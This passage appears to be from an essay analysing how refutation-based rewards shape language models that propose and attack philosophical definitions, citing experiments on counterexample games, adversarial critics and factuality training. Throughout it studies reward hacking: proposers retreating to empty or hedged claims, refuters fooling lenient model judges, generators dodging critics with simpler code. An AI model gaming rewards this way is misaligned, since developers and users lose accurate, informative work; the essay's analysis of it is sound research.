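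A model could combine several of these methods into one formula for every concept, such as "something is an X if and only if an infallible judge of Xs would call it one". *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* also describes models that settled on one template regardless of the input. Drucker and Mahowald instructed the models that repaired definitions not to switch to a different concept, trivialise the definition or merely list exceptions. A reward only for avoiding refutation does not penalise any of these, or a clause that excludes Gettier cases by name.

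### Three theses and three rewards

Suppose a proposer can choose among three theses about knowledge. The bold thesis states exact conditions and has a 20% chance of surviving and a content score of 1. The hedged thesis states the same conditions but allows exceptions in unusual circumstances, so it has a 70% chance of surviving and a content score of 0.4. The empty thesis always survives and has a content score of 0. The numbers are invented, but we would expect the same order.

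We can reward the proposer in three ways:

- 1 if the thesis survives and 0 if it doesn't.
- The thesis's content if it survives and 0 if it doesn't.
- The thesis's content if it survives and −1 if it doesn't.

The average rewards are:

| Thesis | Survival only | Survival times content | With a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Hedged | 0.70 | 0.28 | −0.02 |
| Empty | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

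The first reward favours the empty thesis, and the second favours the hedged one. With the penalty, the hedged thesis earns 0.4 in 70% of cases and loses 1 in the other 30%, for an average of 0.28 − 0.30 = −0.02, so the proposer does best to say nothing or to assert something without content.

The last result is close. If the penalty were 0.9 instead of 1, the hedged thesis would earn 0.01 on average and beat silence. In general, if a thesis has content v and the penalty is c, it is worth stating only if its chance of surviving is more than c / (c + v). With a penalty of 1, the bold thesis would need a chance of over 50%, and the hedged thesis over 71%. So a fixed penalty discourages modest claims more than ambitious ones, because a modest claim earns less when it survives and loses just as much when it fails.

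The bold thesis is never the best choice under these rewards. Popper would probably have recommended proposing it anyway, because he thought that only improbable theories are worth testing and that we learn from our mistakes. Gettier's refutation of the justified-true-belief analysis of knowledge taught epistemologists a lot, but each reward gives zero or less for proposing a refuted thesis.

A better proposer's bold theses would survive more often. If their chance of surviving rose from 20% to 30%, they would score higher than the hedged thesis under the second reward. But training favours whatever gets the most reward now. As the model produces fewer bold theses, it gets less feedback on them, and it may stop writing them before it has learned to write good ones.

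### What the refuter learns

The refuter scores 1 if the judge accepts its counterexample and 0 otherwise, even when it concedes that the analysis is correct. Kalai and colleagues studied tests with similar scoring, where a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer or an "I don't know" scores 0. They show that abstaining is never the best choice on such a test, because some answer always has a chance of being right. For example, a model that guesses a stranger's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of scoring the point. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) similarly conjectures that when a model's reward depends only on its final answer, guessing an answer and then checking it is always a better strategy than giving up.

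A refuter does best by always offering a counterexample, even to "a brother is a male sibling", because it loses nothing if the counterexample is rejected and the judge might wrongly accept it. The same signal rewards the proposer for saying nothing.

The refuter is also rewarded for any counterexample the judge accepts, correct or not. On the 60 counterexamples that people checked in Drucker and Mahowald's study, the human judges accepted 32% on average and the model judge accepted 60%. If a developer used that model as the judge in training, the refuter could be rewarded for many counterexamples that most people would reject. Human judges would not remove the problem completely, because they would reward what Williamson calls fool's counterexamples, which seem right because everyone uses the same faulty rule of thumb, as much as genuine ones.

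The signal also doesn't distinguish important counterexamples from trivial ones. Drucker and Mahowald asked their judges to rate each counterexample's importance separately, from a trivial edge case to a fundamental flaw. A bare refutation signal would be the same for Gettier's ten coins as for a bread bowl, which one of the models offered as a counterexample to a definition of a sandwich.

These problems get worse as the proposer's theses become emptier. Suppose the refuter finds a genuine counterexample to 80% of bold theses, and the judge mistakenly accepts a bad counterexample in 5% of the remaining cases. Then 81% of bold theses fail, and only about one failure in eighty is a mistake. If every thesis is empty, 5% fail and every failure is a mistake, so the refuter would be learning only how to fool the judge.

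A good refuter could attack vagueness by showing that a vague thesis is false on one reading and trivial on the other. "Other things being equal, a justified true belief is knowledge" could mean that a justified true belief is knowledge whenever nothing very strange is going on. Russell's stopped clock is a counterexample to that, since clocks often stop. Or it could mean that a justified true belief is knowledge whenever nothing prevents it from being knowledge, which is trivial. This is a good objection, but a trivial thesis has no counterexample, so the refuter gets no reward if the proposer chooses the second reading.

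Whether the attack succeeds therefore depends on how the judge treats unclear wording. In Drucker and Mahowald's study, part of one definition of accusing someone was saying that they did something wrong. The refuter's counterexample was a mother telling her child, "You left the milk out again." Three of the five human judges accepted it, and one thought that the definition handled the case correctly. The fifth pointed out that the definition could mean either saying that someone did something that is in fact wrong or saying that what they did was wrong. The definition fails if a majority of judges is enough to refute it, but it survives if they have to be unanimous, which gives an ambiguous definition an advantage over a clear one.

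### From refutation to scepticism

Suppose the proposer may also answer that a concept has no analysis. To refute "knowledge has no analysis", the refuter would have to produce an analysis of knowledge and establish that it is correct. A refutation signal never establishes that an analysis is correct. It shows at most that nobody has found an accepted counterexample so far, and the proposer can reply that somebody will find one later.

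The sceptic claims that every analysis gets some possible case wrong. No finite number of refutations can prove this, because there are always more analyses to try. But each refutation seems to support scepticism, and any analysis not yet refuted looks like one that will fail later.

Taken literally, the sceptic's thesis is false, because "S knows P if and only if S knows P" is correct. The sceptic must mean that no informative analysis exists. Without a definition of "informative", the sceptic can dismiss any successful analysis as uninformative.

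Wittgenstein thought that games have no single feature in common. Drucker and Mahowald note that Bernard Suits defended a definition of games in *The Grasshopper* (1978). Roughly, players try to reach a goal while following rules that forbid the most efficient means, and they accept the rules because the rules make the activity possible. Golfers, for example, could get the ball into the hole much faster by carrying it. Even if Suits is right, a refuter could bring up children's make-believe with no fixed rules, which a model in the study used against another definition of a game. Four of the five human judges denied that this was a game, but the model judge counted it as one. So Suits's definition would survive with most of the human judges but might fail with the model judge, and neither result would refute the sceptic.

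Rewarding content does not solve this problem, because the sceptic's thesis rules something out. If the judge gives it a content score of only 0.3, it earns 0.30 under the second reward because it always survives. That is slightly more than the hedged thesis earns. With the penalty, it still earns 0.30, and silence earns 0. Under either reward, scepticism would be the highest-scoring answer available.

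A system rewarded only for avoiding refutation would learn to deny that a concept has an analysis whether or not it has one, so its denials would not be evidence that the concept has none. Williamson may still be right that "know" has no analysis.

A sceptic could instead point out that philosophers have proposed many analyses of knowledge and refuted nearly all of them. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely philosophers were to find a correct analysis if one existed. Suppose we start with a 50% probability that one exists. If it does, and each of a hundred proposals had an independent 1% chance of being it, they would all miss it about 37% of the time. After a hundred failures, the probability that one exists falls to about 27%. If each proposal had a 0.1% chance, it falls only to about 48%.

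The evidence is also weaker if philosophers would probably have rejected a correct analysis. In the earlier example of fifty rounds of testing, a correct analysis has only an 8% chance of surviving. At that rate, even if each proposal has a 1% chance of being correct, a hundred failures lower the probability that a correct analysis exists only to about 48%.

A record of failures from a training run would be worse evidence than the philosophers' record, because the refuter is rewarded for finding failures and never for reporting that a definition is correct. The training record would therefore give a biased estimate of how many definitions are wrong.

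It is less clear whether a refuter's habits would turn into a general belief that analyses always fail. A developer might well train a single model in both roles and then use it to answer people's questions. As a refuter, that model would have seen thousands of definitions, objected to all of them, and never been rewarded for agreeing. It could easily keep objecting when it answers those questions.

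On the other hand, the model's instructions tell it which role it has, so it could learn to object only when asked to, just as defence barristers don't conclude that everyone is innocent. A refuter also has to be confident about cases. To use the ten coins case against JTB, it must claim that Smith does not know, and a model that doubted whether anyone can apply the concept of knowledge correctly would be bad at this. So the habit of refuting seems more likely to produce a model that has firm views about cases and distrusts every general theory than one that is sceptical about everything. A developer could check by asking the model, outside the game, whether "a triangle is a polygon with three sides" has any counterexamples.

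### Exams that punish silence

Other parts of a model's training discourage silence. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests of language models and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". They argue that models keep making things up partly because developers optimise them for tests like these. A model trained both on such tests and on a refutation signal would be under pressure to answer without being refuted.

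The two pressures need not cancel out. Right-or-wrong tests discourage vagueness because they have an answer key. If the question is when someone was born, "30 September" can earn the point and "sometime in autumn" probably won't. The analysis of knowledge has no answer key, so a proposer forbidden to say "I don't know" could still be vague. It would probably learn to give an answer that sounds like an analysis but rules out very little.

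Kalai and colleagues propose including in each question the confidence a model needs before answering. If the threshold is t, a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points and "I don't know" loses none. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 9 points at 90%. The formula for the three theses gives the same thresholds when a thesis has a content of 1.

They also count hedging and omitting details among the ways a model can signal uncertainty, which is a fair defence of the hedged thesis. A philosopher who is only 70% sure of her analysis should say so or qualify it. But a refutation signal rewards qualifications just as much when the proposer has no doubts, and rewards them most when they make the thesis untestable.

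### How much earlier training matters

Before it ever meets a refutation signal, a language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including a lot of philosophy that makes definite claims. Developers often add a penalty to the reward for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour. If training continued until it could improve no further, the probability of each answer would be proportional to

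p × e^(r/β),

where p is the answer's probability before this training, r is its average reward, and β is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the proposer initially gives the bold thesis 90% of the time, the hedged thesis 9.9% of the time and the empty one 0.1% of the time. The developer then rewards only survival. If the penalty weight β is 0.5, the trained proposer gives the bold thesis 77% of the time and the empty one 0.4% of the time. If β is 0.05, it gives the empty thesis 80% of the time and the bold one less than 0.01% of the time. The reward is the same in both cases, and an initially rare answer becomes the most common only when the penalty is weak.

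Something like this seems to happen in practice. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, trained models with a reward that closely resembles a refutation signal. A checker compared each answer with documents from the web, and the model received 1 if the checker found no contradiction and 0 otherwise. One model learned to give brief, uninformative answers when the penalty for moving away from its earlier behaviour was weak, but its answers stayed informative when they tripled the penalty.

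With suitable penalties, the average number of claims in short biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Nearly all the claims the model dropped were therefore false. On one set of factual questions, it declined to answer 55.2% of them, mostly ones it would have got wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

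This is the best evidence that a refutation signal need not lead to empty claims, but I doubt it applies to philosophical analysis. The model could already state eight or nine correct facts about a typical person, so it could raise its reward by dropping the false claims and keeping those facts, which hardly changed its behaviour. An analysis of knowledge is a single claim, and as far as we know, every informative one that a model could have learned from philosophers has counterexamples or is in dispute. If the model dropped everything a good refuter could attack, it might have little left except the necessary conditions that most philosophers already accept. A strong penalty for departing from what it said before would keep more content in its theses but would not make them more likely to be true.

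### Which reward leads to which tendency

If the reward depends on survival alone, the proposer's answers should drift towards silence, or towards vagueness if the rules require an answer. The drift will be slower the more strongly the developer ties the model to its earlier behaviour. Rewarding content as well should produce hedged theses, or scepticism if "no analysis exists" counts as an answer with content. If the penalty for refutation is large enough, the proposer should assert only theses it is very likely to get right, and there may be few of those for most philosophical concepts. A refuter that earns nothing for conceding will probably object to every thesis.

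The predictions about the proposer assume that the refuter and the judge treat vague wording leniently. If the judge held every thesis to its most natural reading, vague theses would lose much of their advantage, and the proposer would have more reason to state its theses precisely. Silence and scepticism would remain just as safe, since neither relies on vague wording.

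## What experiments with language models show

Nobody seems to have trained a language model on refutations of philosophical analyses, so the predictions about silence, vagueness and scepticism remain untested on such analyses. Drucker and Mahowald had models attack and repair definitions for many rounds, but did not train them on the results. Other researchers have trained models against a critic or a checker, but on biographies, factual questions and computer programs.

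### Fifty rounds of attack and repair

Drucker and Mahowald chose twenty concepts, ten expressed by nouns, such as "friend", "expert" and "weed", and ten by verbs, such as "lie", "forgive" and "cheat". Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a short first definition of each. A friend, for instance, was a person you like who also likes you. A model then had to describe a realistic case that the definition got wrong, and a fresh copy of a model had to revise the definition. The revised definition went into the next round.

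In one version of the experiment, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random. Each concept went through six chains of fifty rounds, for 6,000 rounds in all. In the other version, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, wrote both the counterexamples and the repairs in six chains of ten rounds per concept, for 1,200 rounds in all. In half of the chains the models received only the current definition, and in the other half they received every earlier counterexample and repair.

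Opus 4.5 was also the main judge. It decided whether each counterexample was valid and graded a sample of the definitions from 1 to 5 for accuracy and for conciseness.

Over fifty rounds, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. The accuracy grade rose a little in the first two rounds and then stopped rising, while the conciseness grade fell from 4.9 to 1.7. The share of counterexamples that the judge accepted fell from 48% to 9%.

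The models were told not to merely list exceptions, but their longer definitions tended to turn into lists of special cases. The experiment did not reward them for surviving counterexamples, so they must have had this habit already. Drucker and Mahowald suggest that models may treat length as a sign of quality. If so, a developer who trained them on whether their definitions were refuted would be starting with models that already respond to objections by adding clauses.

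### Why the counterexamples ran out

If a developer had given the proposer 1 point for every round without an accepted counterexample, its average reward would have risen from 0.52 to 0.91, although the judge's accuracy grades for the definitions were hardly higher after fifty rounds than after two.

The later definitions may have survived partly because they were better. Some of the early improvement was probably real. When Opus 4.5 played both parts, 69% of the counterexamples to the first definitions were valid, compared with 42% to 50% in the next two rounds and 17% to 30% from the sixth round on. The first definitions had obvious flaws, such as requiring games to be fun, that a single repair could remove. Later repairs may also have improved the definitions without changing their grades, because on a scale from 1 to 5, a definition that newly handles ten obscure cases might get the same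 grade as before.

The later definitions were also harder to attack simply because they were long, and the refuters may have been too weak to find the remaining flaws. If every definition was still false at the end, a refuter's chance of finding a flaw had fallen from 48% to 9%. By the formula in the earlier example of a hundred analyses, a definition's probability of being correct would rise from 0.1 to about 0.18 after it survived a refuter with a 48% chance of finding a flaw, but only to about 0.11 if that chance was 9%. Refuters that could see all the earlier counterexamples did no better than those that could not (35% of their counterexamples were valid in the Opus chains, against 36%), so lack of access to earlier attempts does not explain the difficulty.

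We can't tell from the experiment how much each of these contributed. We could find out by asking philosophers to attack the 95-word definitions, or by planting a known flaw in a long definition and seeing how often the refuter finds it.

The design also makes the flat accuracy grades less surprising, because the repairer had to revise the definition after every counterexample, including the bad ones. A philosopher can instead reject a mistaken counterexample and leave her definition alone. In the chains with three models, the judge accepted only 21% of the counterexamples it examined, so roughly forty of the fifty repairs in a typical chain responded to a flaw that was not there, which reliably produces overfitting.

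Drucker and Mahowald contrast their models with philosophers, whose analyses they think have improved over long periods, and they mention work on causation. The comparison is informal because they did not have people play the same game. Williamson would also deny that the analyses of knowledge improved at all.

More capable models than these now exist and might well do better. Against the same first definitions, 69% of Opus 4.5's counterexamples were valid, compared with 48% for the three older or mixed models. But a better refuter would not necessarily lead to better definitions, because the repairer must also find a repair that does more than add another exception.

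### How far the judges agreed

All of these percentages depend on a language model's verdicts. To check those verdicts, Drucker, Mahowald and three graduate students in philosophy judged 60 counterexamples from early in the Opus chains, without knowing which round each came from. The model accepted about twice as many of them as the human judges did.

Five people each judged the same 60 items, giving 300 human verdicts. Opus 4.5 disagreed with 108 of them, and in 96 of those cases the model accepted a counterexample that the person had rejected. The model accepted 60% of the counterexamples overall, so human judges agreed with it only 47% of the time when it accepted one (84 of 180 verdicts) and 90% of the time when it rejected one (108 of 120).

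Drucker and Mahowald suggest reading the model's acceptance rates as upper limits on what people would accept. That is probably right for the early rounds but may not be for the late ones. If the 47% and 90% figures held throughout the fifty-round chains, people would accept about 28% of the first counterexamples and about 13% of the last. The 13% is higher than the model's 9% because the model rejects most of the last counterexamples, and people would accept a tenth of those. People's acceptance would still fall, but by about half rather than four fifths. Nobody knows whether the figures hold, since no person judged the counterexamples to the longest definitions.

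People did not agree closely with one another either. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.10 to 0.38 for pairs of human judges and from 0.23 to 0.46 between Opus 4.5 and individual judges. So the model agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another, even though it was far more lenient. Judges who guessed would have a kappa near 0, which is why Drucker and Mahowald conclude that some counterexamples really are better than others. But this agreement is low for judgments that are supposed to show whether a thesis has been refuted.

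The human judges and Opus 4.5 also gave different kinds of reasons. The humans mostly wrote short verdicts, such as "classic!" or "seems totally fine". Opus 4.5 quoted clauses of the definition and sometimes appealed to authority, for example by citing developmental psychologists and game theorists when it counted make-believe without rules as a game. Producing such a reason for a doubtful counterexample is easier than making the counterexample seem right to someone with no theory.

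### Conditions that came and went

Drucker and Mahowald also examined what the definitions required. For each concept, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet list 12 to 16 separate conditions found in the chains, then mark which ones each definition included. They focused on the chains in which Opus 4.5 played both parts.

Nearly every chain for "forgive" kept the condition that a person who forgives gives up resentment. The condition that an expert must understand the principles of a subject, as opposed to just knowing a lot about it, was less stable. Repairers added or removed it about four times per chain over ten rounds, so whether the last definition included it depended partly on when the experiment stopped.

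Definitions of "expert" were less stable than definitions of "forgive", but they were harder to refute. The judge accepted 23% of the counterexamples to definitions of "expert" and 52% of those to definitions of "forgive". Across all the concepts, acceptance rates ranged from 12% for "mistake" to 55% for "neighbour". The rate for each concept was fairly consistent from chain to chain, so the differences reflect something about the concepts and not just luck. Experts may be easier to define than forgiveness, or "expert" may be so vague that almost any definition escapes a clear counterexample, including two that disagree about whether experts need to understand principles.

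For some concepts, the models may simply have memorized a good answer. Drucker and Mahowald point out that philosophers have written a great deal about lying, consent and knowledge, and that the models were trained on this writing.

### Training a proposer against a refuter

The experiment closest to a game between a proposer, a refuter and a judge is one with short biographies in *RLAC* (2025), short for reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic. A generator model wrote an eight-sentence biography of a given person. A critic model picked out one fact as probably wrong, and a checker compared that fact with Wikipedia. If the fact was wrong, the critic scored 1 and the generator 0. Otherwise, the scores were reversed.

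The researchers trained the critic along with the generator. For comparison, they also trained a generator against a critic that never changed, and another with random verdicts in place of the checker's. The average biography from the smaller of their two models then contained the following:

| Training | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 62% |
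| Critic that never changed | 17.8 | 3.8 | 83% |
| Critic trained too | 21.6 | 4.8 | 82% |
| Random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 61% |

The generator made fewer mistakes against the unchanging critic, partly because it stated less, leaving out some correct facts along with the wrong ones. It also made far fewer mistakes against a critic that kept learning, but it stated more correct facts than before. It learned nothing useful when the judge's verdicts were random, so the quality of both the critic and the judge mattered a lot.

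Facts challenged by the unchanging critic soon turned out to be correct about 81% of the time. For the improving critic, the figure was still only about 60% after sixteen rounds. A developer who looked only at these survival rates would have strongly preferred the generator that faced the unchanging critic, although the two generators wrote almost equally accurate biographies and the other one's were more informative.

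The same researchers ran a version with computer programs, which are more like analyses than biographies are, because a program has to give the right output for every possible input, and any input on which it fails is a counterexample. The critic's job was to propose such inputs. Over three rounds, the share of the unchanging critic's proposals that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%. Its tests became minor variations on earlier ones, and the generator learned to avoid them by writing simpler or shorter programs instead of fixing the bugs. The share for the improving critic stayed above 39%. On a standard set of programming problems, the generator's success rate rose from 91.5% to 92.1% with the unchanging critic and to 93.3% with the improving one.

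This result is some evidence that refuters in the Counterexample Game were running out of good objections, since they also did not learn between rounds. It also suggests that the most pessimistic predictions about a proposer are less likely to come true if the refuter improves with it. But I don't expect the result to carry over fully to philosophy. A program gives a definite output when run, so vagueness could not protect the generator from refutation, and Wikipedia is much more reliable on birthplaces than anyone's judgments are on Gettier cases.

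### Rarer, vaguer or longer

Other training experiments show how a model's claims change when a checker decides its reward, though they did not include a refuter that learns. The direction of the change seems to depend on what is rewarded.

Rewards that punish errors tend to make claims rarer. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, gave a model 1 point for a correct answer to a factual question and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for "I don't know":

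| Reward for "I don't know" | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for silence from −0.5 to 0 prevented many wrong answers and lost very few correct ones. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 lost more correct answers than it prevented wrong ones. A refutation signal that treats silence as unrefuted is more generous than any of these settings, because it rewards silence as much as a correct answer. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical model, uses the name "penalty-induced conservatism" for a related problem, in which a model shortens its answers to avoid penalties for factual errors. The developers responded by making the strength of the penalty depend on how well the answer did its medical job.

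Training a language model to increase the share of its claims that a checker can support tends to make the claims vaguer. The training method in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, which gives 1 or 0 for a whole answer, mostly removed false claims, as described in the last section. When Chen and colleagues compared the two rewards, the model rewarded for the share of supported claims replaced informative details with general, trivially true statements. Its score on a test in which a model judge rates how helpful answers are fell from 54.7 to 42.2, while the score of the model trained with 1 or 0 hardly changed.

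A model rewarded for the share of its claims that are true can raise its reward by adding platitudes. If an answer contains eight true claims and two false ones, adding ten platitudes raises the share from 80% to 90%, whereas an all-or-nothing reward stays at 0 until the false claims are gone. An analysis is a single thesis, so a model proposing one could not offset its mistakes by adding true claims. It would have to hedge the thesis itself, and none of these experiments measured whether models learn to do that.

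Rewarding a model for the number of supported claims does not solve the problem. Chen and colleagues also tried adding this reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. Supported claims rose from 30.0 to 38.3 per answer, but a judge preferred the model's answers to the original model's only 36.9% of the time, down from 43.5%. The extra claims were mostly general statements that were less relevant to the question. The team also describes models that learned to write much shorter answers when rewarded only for accuracy. In their published comparison, though, the total number of claims fell only from 45.6 to 40.1, so this effect is not always equally strong.

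Sometimes answers grow longer instead. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), language models graded the answers of smaller models in training. On one set of professional questions, the answers grew to nearly the limit of 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and between 35% and 96% of them were cut off by the end of training. In one run on finance questions, the share rose from 9% to 96%. The training included no effective penalty for moving away from the model's earlier behaviour. The researchers say they can't tell whether the longer answers were more useful or just better at pleasing the grader. The same doubt applies to the 95-word definitions, which grew without any training.

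One more experiment addresses the repairers' habit of giving in to every objection. In *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (2025), a model proposes a solution to a problem. If the solution is wrong, a helpful critic points out the mistake. If it is right, a misleading critic invents one, and the model wins only if it sticks to its answer. A model trained this way might learn to tell real counterexamples from spurious ones. But the researchers must know whether a solution is right before they can assign it a critic, and nobody can tell them whether an analysis of knowledge is right.

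## What could be added to the refutation signal

Nobody can tell a developer whether an analysis of knowledge is right, so anything added to the refutation signal has to reward some other feature that people can assess. There are at least six candidates. Each closes a gap in the signal, but only by relying on judgements that counterexamples were supposed to make unnecessary.

### A penalty for length

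A developer could subtract points for every word in a definition. In the fifty-round chains that Drucker and Mahowald ran, a proposer rewarded for survival would have gained 0.39 points a round while its definitions grew by 84 words. A penalty of half a point per hundred words would have subtracted 0.42 points, slightly more than the gain.

Such a penalty would discourage the proposer from adding a clause after every objection and keep definitions short enough for a judge to check. Drucker and Mahowald also recommend trying to correct language models' apparent bias towards long texts. If the judge is a model with the same bias, its verdicts may need correcting too.

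A penalty for length could be added to the refutation signal, but a short definition can be empty. "A justified true belief that is not a Gettier case" takes only ten words. A correct definition may also need to be long. Bernard Suits's definition of a game mentions the players' goal, the rules and the players' reason for accepting the rules. A heavy penalty for length might instead favour "an activity done for fun", which is refuted by the example of a stressed poker professional.

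The developer could instead fix a list of basic words and penalize any other word as heavily as its full definition. "Gettier case" would then add as much to the penalty as an explanation of what a Gettier case is. The penalty would depend on who writes the list, though. Goodman's speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would list those words and penalize "green" more heavily. Another option is to penalize only idle conditions, which are those that can be deleted without making the definition get an accepted case wrong. This would not penalize the "or" clauses that Sosa's defender added after a mistaken verdict on Henry and the fake barns, because the definition needs them to get other cases right.

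### Cases that the proposer has not seen

Suppose philosophers agree on verdicts for 200 cases. The developer shows the proposer 100 of them and scores its definition on the other 100. Machine learning researchers routinely test models this way to catch overfitting.

The proposer should not apply its own definition to the new cases, since it could interpret a phrase like "in the right way" to fit each verdict. Two people who don't know the verdicts could apply the definition instead, and the developer could count a case as wrong if the two disagree about what the definition implies. A definition of a neighbour that required "close proximity" would then lose points if they disagreed about whether the family two miles away is close, whereas a refutation signal did not penalise the definition for that case.

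With 100 cases the score is only approximate. A definition that gets 90 of them right probably has a true success rate between about 84% and 96%, so the test is too small to distinguish it from one that gets 88 right. A developer who scores thousands of definitions on the same 100 cases will also find some that do well by luck, like the best guesser among Schapire's students. So the developer needs a steady supply of new cases. These must also be new to the language model, whose training data probably includes the fake barn and stopped clock cases.

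The verdict on each case still depends on judgement. In Drucker and Mahowald's study, the model judge agreed with the majority of human judges on whether a counterexample was valid only 68% of the time. Using only cases on which nearly everyone agrees would help, but it would exclude cases like Henry's, which the surviving accounts of knowledge disagree about. If people share a faulty rule of thumb, the hidden verdicts would also still contain the same mistakes as the visible ones, and a definition that reproduces those mistakes would score higher than a correct one.

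### Cases that separate two survivors

A refuter could also look for a case on which two surviving definitions disagree. The developer can reward it for finding one without waiting for a verdict on the case, because the judge only has to apply both definitions.

Take the safety account and Sosa's account of knowledge as apt belief. A true belief can be safe or not, and apt or not, which gives four kinds of case:

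| | Safe | Not safe |
|---|---|---|
| Apt | Both accounts: knows | Only Sosa's account: knows |
| Not apt | Only the safety account: knows | Both accounts: does not know |

The refuter can ignore two of these cells. Henry's case belongs in the top right, and philosophers disagree about whether he knows. So the refuter should look in the bottom left for a belief that could not easily have been false but whose truth has nothing to do with the believer's skill.

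Duncan Pritchard published such a case in 2012. A man reads the temperature of a room from a broken thermometer whose reading drifts at random. Whenever he looks, a helper hidden in the room adjusts the heating so that the temperature matches the reading. His beliefs are safe, since the helper never fails. But he is right because the room changes to fit the thermometer, not because he is good at finding out the temperature. Most philosophers would deny that he knows the temperature.

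If they are right, safety is not enough to turn true belief into knowledge, although it may still be necessary. Suppose Sosa's account was twice as probable as the safety account before the verdict, and verdicts on such cases are right 90% of the time. The verdict multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9, making Sosa's account 18 times as probable as the safety account.

A defender of safety could now require a belief to be both safe and apt. Pritchard drew a similar conclusion. The amended account disagrees with Sosa's only about beliefs that are apt but not safe, and all of those share the disputed feature of Henry's belief. If people's verdicts on them divide evenly, they don't change the odds between the two accounts. It may still be worth looking for a version of the case that gets a clearer response, as Turri did with the hooligan who blows up the barn.

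The method fails when two definitions agree in every possible case, such as the definitions of a triangle by its sides and by its angles. The refuter will search forever for a case that separates them. Unless someone can prove that the definitions are equivalent, the developer won't know whether no such case exists or the refuter is too weak to find one.

### Credit for content

As the three invented theses showed, multiplying the reward for survival by a thesis's content favours a hedged thesis or scepticism. This is partly because the proposer loses the whole reward to a single counterexample, and so has a reason to say little.

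The developer could score each case separately instead. The definition earns 1 point for each case it gets right, loses 1 for each it gets wrong, and earns nothing for a case it leaves open. The earlier proposer with a 95% chance of being right about each of 1,024 kinds of case then earns 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 points on average for every kind it settles. It should therefore settle all of them, for an average of about 922 points, rather than just twenty. The thesis that knowledge has no analysis earns nothing, because it settles no cases.

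This removes most of the reward for vagueness, but a refuted definition can now score very well. If one belief in a thousand is a Gettier case, JTB scores 998 points out of a possible 1,000. The developer can increase the penalty for mistakes, but if it exceeds 19 points, a proposer with a 95% chance of being right does best to abstain. Somebody also has to decide whether Gettier's ten coins case should count for more than an ordinary case, which is a judgement about what the analysis is for. And if Williamson is right that "know" has no analysis, this reward would train the system never to give that answer.

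### Credit for consequences elsewhere

A definition can also have consequences for other subjects, as Williamson's principles about evidence and assertion showed for knowledge. The developer could award points for those that turn out to be right, so that a definition that unifies several subjects scores higher than one that only fits the cases.

Drucker and Mahowald's example of a simple analysis is that lying is saying something you don't believe. Some philosophers add that a liar must intend to deceive. Thomas Carson imagined a witness who is afraid of a murderer's friends and testifies that he saw nothing. The witness knows that a video shows him watching the murder and that nobody will believe him, so he doesn't intend to deceive anyone. If he is still lying, then lying doesn't require an intent to deceive.

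If people disagree about whether the witness lied, we can ask why lying is wrong. If lying is wrong because it deceives people, the stricter definition fits better, since it covers only statements that are wrong for that reason. If it is wrong because a speaker gives his word that something is true and breaks it, the witness is also a liar. The points depend on the judge's theory of why lying is wrong, and a judge with a false theory will take points away from a correct definition.

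An experiment can sometimes test a consequence of a proposed condition. The models' definitions sometimes included and sometimes dropped the condition that an expert must understand the principles of a subject. If we assume that experts handle unfamiliar problems better than other people, we could test this condition by giving cases of a rare disease to doctors who understand how diseases work and to doctors who have only memorised symptoms. If the first group does better, that is some evidence for the condition, though it is only as good as our assumption about experts.

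The judge should choose the consequences before seeing the definition. Otherwise the proposer could supply principles that make it look good.

### A separate question about purpose

Finally, the developer could have someone write down what the concept is for before the proposer starts, then ask judges whether the definition would serve that purpose. This is the only one of the six additions that could show that a concept needs replacing.

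Carlsmith discusses manipulation, a concept for which this matters. He thinks people care a great deal about not being manipulated but have a poor understanding of what manipulation is. Brainwashing is clearly manipulation, but it is less clear whether emotional rhetoric is. Suppose an AI system can predict that a person will agree to a plan if it describes the plan one way and refuse if it describes it another way. It can't get guidance by asking her whether a description would be manipulative, since her answer will also depend on how it words that question.

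Our verdicts about manipulation come from dealings between people, who can seldom predict one another as well as the system can. A definition could therefore fit all those verdicts and still be no use to the system. Judges could instead ask whether a system that followed the definition would leave people able to make up their own minds.

The developer should keep this score separate from the others. A definition that serves a purpose well but fits existing verdicts badly may be a good replacement, like the zoologists' Piscis, and averaging the two scores would hide that. People must also agree on the purpose, and an advertiser and a consumer group would probably want different concepts of manipulation.

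### Grading the reasoning

To use all six additions, a developer would have to decide how many points each is worth, which is itself a philosophical question. It might be easier to grade the reasoning for a thesis than to score the thesis.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) takes this approach. Nobody has the correct answers to conceptual questions, but the paper argues that people find it easier to agree on how good an argument is than on whether its conclusion is true, especially if they can see the arguments it responds to. For example, philosophers still disagree about utilitarianism, but both sides recognise many of the same arguments as important. The dataset contains ratings of 951 critiques of philosophical and other conceptual positions, about half of them written by language models. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) lists the scales that raters used,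 which include correctness, clarity, "dead weight" and how central the criticised point is to the position. Rewarding a refuter on these scales would encourage it to prefer counterexamples like Gettier's ten coins to ones like a bread bowl.

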